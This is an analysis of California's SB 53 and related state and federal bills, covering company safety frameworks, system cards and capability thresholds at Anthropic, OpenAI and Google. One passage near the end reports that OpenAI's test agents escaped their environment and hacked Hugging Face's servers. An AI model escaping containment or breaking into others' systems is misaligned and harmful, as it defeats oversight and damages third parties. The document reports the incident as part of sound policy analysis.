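Legislators took the duty to have a framework at all from developers' practice, which they credit in finding (l) of SB 53. They did not name a particular company's document, and the developers had taken the idea from METR. Anthropic and GovAI both describe company frameworks as an influence on the act. Anthropic has an interest in that account, since it had hoped from the beginning that its policy would inform legislation, but the finding supports it independently.

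A common source better explains the ten subjects. METR's proposal and the Seoul commitments had already combined thresholds, safeguards and internal accountability, and they were available to both companies and legislators. The definition of a frontier AI framework originated independently, since its distinctive words came from SB 1047.

### What changes when the framework is law

A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Companies had already promised in Seoul to write and publish frameworks, so the legal novelty is the duty to comply with them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

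The act also bars any frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Each company still decides what its framework promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers had only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can therefore enforce the commitments a company has written, but cannot object that they are too weak.

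The wording of each promise therefore matters. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it could satisfy without consulting anyone. Elsewhere, OpenAI more firmly promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes its finding on whether a model has reached a capability threshold as a "holistic judgment". To prove a violation, the attorney general would probably have to show that OpenAI had ignored its own conclusion or not followed its process.

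Precise promises carry more legal risk. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin, and some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal. It then extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a duty to make informal estimates.

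That revision came a year before Newsom signed SB 53, so the act played no part in it. Under SB 53, each lapse could have counted as a failure to comply with the company's own framework, though an attorney general would be unlikely to sue over three days. A company's lawyers now have a reason to prefer "regularly" to "every three months". The act's only opposing incentive to be specific is the requirement to address all ten subjects.

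### When a developer loosens a commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good test of how the law responds when a company weakens a promise. The March 2025 version described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety and security measures that would keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

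Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

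Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if some competitors are careless and close behind, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

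Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, and that some safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible without government help. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

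Critics doubted that a promise with such exceptions was worth much. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the revision, that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no developer's safety commitments could be trusted. The disagreement is partly about what the original policy was for. Stopping only if rivals do is a reasonable answer to the collective action problem, but a company with that policy no longer gives the public much assurance about its own models.

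SB 53 had little bearing on this revision, because the RSP is not Anthropic's framework under the act. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said it would use this document to comply with SB 53, while the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy" (Anthropic). Loosening the RSP did not by itself modify the compliance framework, so it did not trigger the duty to justify a change. Anthropic still published its reasons on the day the new RSP took effect.

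Suppose instead that Anthropic had put the original promise in its compliance framework. The act would then have applied as follows:

1. Until Anthropic changed the framework, it had to keep the promise. Training a dangerous model without the required safeguards would have been a violation.
2. Anthropic would have had to consider whether the change was a "material modification". The act does not define the term, but dropping a central commitment would be hard to describe as anything else.
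3. Within 30 days of the change, Anthropic would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification.
4. From then on, Anthropic would have had to follow the new version and describe its compliance honestly.

No official would have had to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for a good justification. A company could justify a change by saying that its competitors are moving faster, if that were true. The 30-day rule also does not require advance notice, so a company could loosen its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish its reasons a few weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report with the model.

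The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to justify changes because it covers anything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk. Under the ban, Anthropic could not lawfully have left the old promise on its website while knowingly operating under weaker rules.

In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That description is fair as long as the commitment is in the document the act covers. Obsolete's article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had reported in May 2025 that the company itself dropped an early promise about ASL-4 when it released Claude 4 Opus. The page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it. If a promise like that were in a compliance framework, a material change to it would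 now require a published justification.

OpenAI also keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of an approach that goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI had loosened the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas instead of four and no longer includes persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were divided over the revision.

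A company can have legitimate reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. The statute defines catastrophic risk differently than the companies do, and a voluntary policy can change faster as research advances. But keeping two documents also lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carries no penalty under the framework duty.

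In California, the developer likewise still decides whether to hold back a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. SB 53 relies on developers being willing, since it gives no official the power to order a pause.

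### Minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would keep California's method and add minimum standards. A large developer would still have to write, publish and comply with its own framework, covering nine subjects that largely follow California's ten. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The Under Secretary would have to review the regulations every year and set criteria for what counts as a material modification.

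A developer that loosened a commitment under this bill would again have 30 days to publish a justification. But an honest explanation would no longer be enough, because the new text would also have to meet the federal minimum. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework.

The largest developers, those that over three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would face a further check. Each would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework was adequate, with a report at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A promise that depends on competitors' behaviour could fail this test even if fully disclosed, although a verifier who expected large benefits from a model might accept a good deal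 of risk.

The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, developers would get a single set of rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, published by the office of Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill is meant to displace.

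How much the minimum standard would change depends on regulations that have not been written yet. The bill would require developers to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches into their frameworks. With 180 days to write the first rules, the Under Secretary might well start from the policies that companies have already published. The minimum could then end up close to what developers had chosen for themselves.

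## System cards as the statutory transparency report

A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. SB 53 also requires a transparency report on each model, and a developer can meet that duty with a system card.

### What a developer must publish

A company must publish the report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The California Legislature defined deploying as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no report. Before the law, developers did not always publish by release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

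Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must state seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these requires a word about tests or risks. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework
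- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

The act sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

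Large developers also have some say over when a report is due. The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

### The system card clause

Under the clause on system cards, a developer that publishes the required information inside a larger document "shall be deemed in compliance". The clause covers only a developer that "publishes the information described" in the two lists, so it is not a safe harbour for any document with the right title. A 200-page card with no summary of the risk assessments would fall short. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause as a clarification, which also suggests that it specifies only where the information may appear.

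The clause still helps developers, who can keep publishing one document. But using a card as the transparency report increases their legal exposure, because the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers passages the developer was free to leave out. The good-faith exemption reduces that exposure, though a cautious lawyer might still advise a shorter card.

The record shows that legislators borrowed the names "system card" and "model card" from developers. In July 2025 the committee noted that developers usually made such disclosures in model cards, and the act then referred to cards by name. The record does not show why legislators added the clause, which does not appear in the committee's July summary of the bill.

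"Transparency report" is better classed as a term from a common source. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers used it for reports on significant new releases, and Google had been using it since 2010 for its counts of government requests for user data. The seven basic facts also have more than one possible source. The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues included the model's date, its intended uses and an address for questions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to provide the release date, the intended tasks, the usage policy and the types of input and output.

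### What the July 2025 draft would have required

In July, the committee told members that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could give the false impression that some models were inherently safer or better than others. A developer that tests and reports little may appear to have a safer model than one that tests thoroughly and describes every problem. The committee also relayed the state expert working group's comparison to tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The transparency report was supposed to prevent AI developers from doing the same.

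The July draft was accordingly much more specific than the act that Governor Newsom signed.

| Subject | Draft of July 2025 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own risk assessments | Results, steps taken against the risks, and results of tests of those steps | Summaries of the assessments, their results and other steps under the framework |
| Assessments by outside contractors | The same information as for the developer's own | A summary of the extent of outsiders' involvement |
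| Terms of outsiders' access | When and how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | No requirement |
| Reasons for release | If release would pose a catastrophic risk: the reasoning, how the developer reached the decision, and the limitations of its assessments | No requirement |
| Risks from internal use | Assessments published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to the California Office of Emergency Services |

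The most serious loss from the July draft may be the requirement to disclose an outside evaluator's terms of access, which readers need to judge the test. An evaluator might have only three days with an early version of a model, need the developer's permission to publish, and truthfully report finding nothing alarming. Under the act, the developer can summarise that involvement without mentioning the three days or the permission. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed this kind of limit in its 2023 GPT-4 card, which said that the Alignment Research Center had not tested the released version.

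Only a developer releasing a model that it believed posed a catastrophic risk would have had to state publicly why it was doing so and how much its tests might have missed. In July the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also agreed to strengthen this part by requiring developers to give the reasoning behind their conclusions about risk.

Legislators seem to have dropped the requirement late. In an analysis dated 26 August 2025, Stanford Law School (2025) scored the bill against a set of AI principles and still gave it credit for requiring the "reasoning behind deployment decisions". The version of 5 September contained only the four summaries. The committee listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, but did not record which opponent objected to which disclosure. Several trade associations opposed the bill or wanted it amended, while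 Anthropic supported it.

The July draft already allowed redactions for cybersecurity and public safety, so the cuts must have had some other cause besides any reasonable worry among legislators that detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses would help attackers.

The final text also conflicts with one of the act's findings, in which the California Legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The act makes the reports mandatory but standardises only the subjects they must cover.

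### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how far a large developer may go beyond the act. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The title page and executive summary alone cover eight of the act's 11 items.

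| Item in SB 53 | What the title page and executive summary contain |
|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com |
| Release date | 1 September 2026, as the date of the card |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; coding and knowledge work among the model's strengths |
| Restrictions on use | Fable blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity; direct access to Mythos is for vetted people and organisations |
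| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) |
| Results | The model could help people with basic training make a known weapon, but falls short of replacing the rare experts needed for a new one; the other two risks are low |
| Third-party involvement | METR tested the model's ability to do AI research |
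| Other steps | Fable keeps the biological safeguards of the previous version |

The remaining items (a way to contact the company, the supported languages and the kinds of output) would take a line each, so a document of three or four pages could probably satisfy the act. Anthropic explicitly links the risk assessments to its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, so they are the assessments the act requires it to summarise.

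The card includes several things that the act does not require. Anthropic admits to "some uncertainty" about its judgement on biological weapons. It also says it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The act requires only a summary of the result, "low", so Anthropic could have left out the earlier rating and the reason for the change. Readers would then not have learned that the company had become more worried.

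Anthropic also discloses more about outside testing than the act requires. It reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of automated research, but describing the extent of METR's involvement would have been enough to comply.

Much of the card covers matters outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic tested how the model handles questions that bear on users' wellbeing and whether it shows bias, and described the results of its standard safety tests as mixed compared with the previous version. It named the cyber tests on which Mythos 5.1 beat another of its models, Claude Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable's safeguards would still block some harmless requests. The act would let Anthropic omit all of this. A legislator would not learn from SB 53's transparency report whether a chatbot is safe for a distressed teenager, but might learn it from a voluntary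 card.

Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card has a subsection on METR's report and an assessment of the model's own welfare, both described in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one heading, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about a risk from the model's autonomy. Critics can make such arguments publicly only because Anthropic published enough of its reasoning, rather than just its results, for them to examine.

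Cards from different companies remain hard to compare. In early September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) tried to compare the published evidence and found that the companies often tested different things. Even where two companies reported the same benchmark, they might have used different versions, tools or settings. The California committee had complained of much the same problem 14 months earlier. SB 53 makes large developers publish something on each subject, but a reader still cannot tell from two cards which model is safer.

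### The clause in other states and in Congress

New York's RAISE Act did not require a transparency report when legislators first passed it in June 2025. The California committee listed this as one of the differences between the two bills. New York added the requirement in the 2026 amendment, along with the system card clause that Illinois later adopted. From 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a developer will have good reason to write one card for all three states.

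*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, finds that the three laws cover broadly the same subjects: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts to the group and describes "a complex coevolution between governments and companies". The system card clause fits that description, since companies invented the document, California gave it a legal function, and companies now write their cards with the statute in mind.

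The phrase has also reached Congress. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, on 26 March 2026 with one Republican and one other Democrat. The bill would let a company comply by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The same 13 words appear in SB 53 for the same purpose. The drafters almost certainly took them from California or a state that had copied California, so the bill is not new evidence that legislators borrow from developers.

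The bill would give the card a different role, however. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have a year to decide what companies must disclose. The bill gives it a long list to start from:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and how the company manages data
- the model's purposes, foreseeable limitations and risks, version history and languages
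- the computing power used to train and run the model
- performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, with the precautions the model takes on riskier questions

The bill names 12 areas for those questions, including weapons and cybersecurity but also medical advice, elections, hiring, housing loans, and information about children and older people. The list is closer to the fairness concerns of the 2018 model card than to catastrophic risk. The bill also covers more companies, since a model with more than 10 million monthly users would qualify regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

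Under H.R. 8094, a company could publish the required information in its system card, but the FTC would decide what that information was and would have to reconsider the requirements every year. Unlike California's law, the bill does not list trade secrets among the permitted grounds for redaction. It would also require companies to describe how they align a model with a "model specification" of intended behaviour. That term resembles the name of OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, but the resemblance is weak evidence on its own that the bill borrowed the term, because engineers use "specification" for all kinds of products.

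### Disputed cards since January 2026

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cyber capability as high. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had misread the framework but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the report it published with the model, OpenAI said that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

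OpenAI had thus used a system card to interpret its framework. Either the card explained what the framework had always meant, or OpenAI had changed a safety commitment in the same document that reported on compliance. The ambiguity makes either account difficult to prove. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially modified framework with a justification, so a sentence in a card would not be enough for such a change. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. The group campaigns on this issue, so its interpretation deserves the same caution as OpenAI's.

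In September the Midas Project made a stronger complaint, this time about missing information. OpenAI had by then published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company had promised to assess each new model in every category and assign it a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers and no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead reported results under its Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cyber rating for Astra.

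OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the newer document explains how its practices under the Preparedness Framework align with regulatory requirements. On that view, the tests in the cards are the ones the law requires, under different headings. This defence is fairly plausible for cyber and weapons risks, which both frameworks cover. It is weakest for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

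If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of its cards, the question is whether the cards adequately summarised the results. If it never assigned them, it may have broken its duty to comply with its framework. The system card clause would not help OpenAI in either case. The cards' length and detail on other subjects would not matter either, because SB 53 makes each large developer's own framework the standard for its report.

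The Midas Project, an outside group, found the gap by comparing two public documents. The comparison showed that the tiers were missing, but not whether OpenAI had done the assessments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted that enforcement would depend on such discoveries. It objected that the act has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and so relies on journalists, whistleblowers or an attorney general who suspects a violation.

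California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since taken action against OpenAI, but over a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

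Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and asking the court to order changes to its business practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law to sue over violations of other statutes.

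SB 53 requires no public report until a developer deploys a model, and according to the complaint, the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. A better system card would therefore not have warned Hugging Face. The July 2025 draft would have required OpenAI to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the signed act only requires it to send summaries of them to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

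## Capability thresholds, from two developers' cards to a California amendment

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back a model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. The legislative record shows where the idea for this requirement came from, which is not true of most of the act. Staff of a California Assembly committee quoted two developers' cards from spring 2025 to argue that the bill should cover thresholds, and the bill's author agreed to add them.

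### Google's early warning on cyberattacks

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; and models that might deceive people and undermine their control. For each, Google defines one or more "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. It also sets an "alert threshold" well below each critical level, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the gap as a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumption is sound only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps.

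Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches the level itself when it can significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their overall cost at least tenfold, compared with using AI tools from 2024. One of Google's examples of a high-impact attack is stealing sensitive data from an organisation with strong security.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in two ways, starting with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. The model solved 75 of 76 easy exercises, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. These exercises were useful mainly for judging whether a model could carry out an attack alone. They could not rule out uplift, because a model might help a human attacker with stages of an attack that the exercises did not cover.

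Google therefore built a broader benchmark from an outside vendor's challenges. It covered reconnaissance, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden. Google set the easy challenges at the level of a college student and the hard ones at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved six of eight easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and four of 12 hard ones.

Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it failed most of the hard challenges, which were the closest to real attacks. But it passed the alert threshold, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. The card does not give the score that triggers the alert, so readers cannot tell how far the model exceeded it.

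Passing the alert threshold did not oblige Google to delay or withdraw the model. The company promised to test more often and speed up its mitigations. The model was already in use when the card appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to critics, releasing the model without a card broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In the first version of the card, dated 16 April, Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The version of 9 May includes the cyber results.

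Google's later models have followed the same pattern. Google reported in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excerpted on the regulatory analysis site ConductAtlas, that the model had again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

### OpenAI's forecast on biological weapons

OpenAI uses two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

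At the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company, and strong security while it develops the model. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, was the first card under this version of the company's framework. OpenAI ran four biological tests on the two models. For some tests it used "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities.

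| Test | Task | Result for o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Give accurate information on five stages of creating a biological threat | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% on every stage; the versions meant for release refused all the operational planning steps |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | Both beat the average human score of 40%, as the older GPT-4o also did |
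| Laboratory protocols | Explain how to fix errors in published protocols, in 108 short-answer questions | Both fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%; only a helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on things people normally learn only by working in the field | Neither beat the experts' consensus score of 80%; both beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |

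In all four tests, the models answered questions. None of the tests directly measured whether a novice with a model could make a weapon, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to judge that from the scores. The group decided that neither model had reached High. OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the added risk limited because experts already know a great deal.

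But several of the tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and the company expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". It had given the same warning in an earlier card for its deep research tool.

Because the models were below High, OpenAI's framework did not require a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which staff assess whether protections are adequate. OpenAI added protections anyway, including a monitoring system that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged in about 1,000 hours of work, the system missed four. The simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after the system blocks them.

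Two months later, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The company was already preparing for such models. For its most sophisticated tests it paired red-teamers with biologists because, as it explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most red-teamers know too little biology to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have no experience of breaking a model's safeguards.

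The cards therefore report different kinds of event. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed a formal threshold, which Google had deliberately set below the level it considered dangerous. The OpenAI models had not crossed any threshold, but the company predicted that later ones would.

### From the cards to the committee

Both passages reached California legislators through the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) quoted the two companies in a section on what had changed since the veto. They argued that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March 2025 draft, and that developers' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They also quoted Anthropic's February statement that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards,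 the stricter set in its own framework. In May, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

In this section the group used the cards as evidence about the models and did not propose a rule about thresholds. Elsewhere it observed that many companies had published thresholds that were supposed to trigger action, but that it was too early to know whether the companies would keep to them. One of the report's eight principles concerns a different kind of threshold, which uses measures such as computing power or number of users to determine which companies a law covers.

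A month later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for a change to SB 53. The 8 July 2025 version of the bill required developers to describe their tests and mitigations but did not mention capability thresholds. In an analysis for the 16 July hearing, the staff wrote that this "may be insufficient to ensure full transparency" about what the models could do. They called thresholds "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem" and quoted the same Google and OpenAI passages as examples.

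The staff argued that thresholds show which risks a developer takes most seriously and when it thinks a model needs mitigations. They added that outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and check whether the developer had reported accurately. According to their analysis, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to the amendment, "[r]ecognizing this".

The staff seem to have taken both quotations from the working group's report without going back to the cards. Their footnotes cite page 12 of the report for both. Bommasani and colleagues had replaced Google's abbreviation "CCL" with "critical capability level" in square brackets, and had joined two passages from the card with a few words of their own. The committee's version has the same brackets and joining words.

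Working from excerpts may also explain why the staff wrote, mistakenly, that both developers "focused on the inclusion of thresholds rather than on testing procedures". That fairly describes the short quotations, but in the cards both companies describe their tests over several pages. The mistake does little damage to the argument for the amendment, since a reader needs to know both how a developer tests a model and what result would worry it.

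The word "ubiquitous" was roughly right, at least for the large developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member firms had published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It added that firms can find it challenging to set thresholds and evaluate models against them.

### The amendment and what survived

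The committee passed the bill with the amendments on 16 July, and the amended text followed a day later, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The amendments added thresholds to a developer's safety protocol, its transparency report and the list of incidents it had to report. Only part of this remains in the act.

| Subject | Amendment of July 2025 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer describes "in specific detail" the thresholds it uses | The developer describes how it "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds |
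| Testing | How it will assess whether a model has reached each threshold | Part of the same description |
| Response | The actions it will take at each threshold | How it approaches applying mitigations on the basis of its assessments |
| Transparency report | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and any actions the developer took as a result | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and other steps under the framework |
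| Notice to the state | A report to the Attorney General within 15 days when a model first reaches a threshold | No requirement |

Section 22757.12(a)(2) of the act contains what remained of the thresholds clause. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "[d]efining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The clause ends with the July amendment's wording, that these "may include multiple tiered thresholds", with a hyphen added.

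The change from describing thresholds "in specific detail" to describing an approach lets developers be vaguer. OpenAI could probably satisfy either version with the framework it published in April 2025, which sets out each threshold and its consequences. A developer that wanted to reveal less could give a general account of how it chooses thresholds and argue that the act requires no more, an argument the July text would have made much harder.

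Legislators rewrote the bill on the Assembly floor in early September, and it then went back to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On 11 September the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told members that the bill had been "substantially amended" since July (hearing transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes limited certain categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. This probably explains why the notice to the Attorney General disappeared, since a model that crosses a threshold in a test has not yet hurt anyone, but the analysis does not mention the notice specifically.

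The main value of the notice would have been its timing. A developer may discover a dangerous capability months before it releases a model, and the July text would have required it to tell the Attorney General within 15 days of the discovery. Under the act, the public may not learn of the capability until the developer releases the model and publishes its transparency report. The state could learn earlier from the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

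Neither of the two passages that inspired the amendment described an event that would clearly have required notice. OpenAI had only predicted that it would cross a threshold. Google had crossed an early-warning alert threshold, but the duty applied to the thresholds that a developer listed in its protocol for identifying a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. Google would have had to report the result if it had listed its alert thresholds there, but not if it had listed only its critical capability levels.

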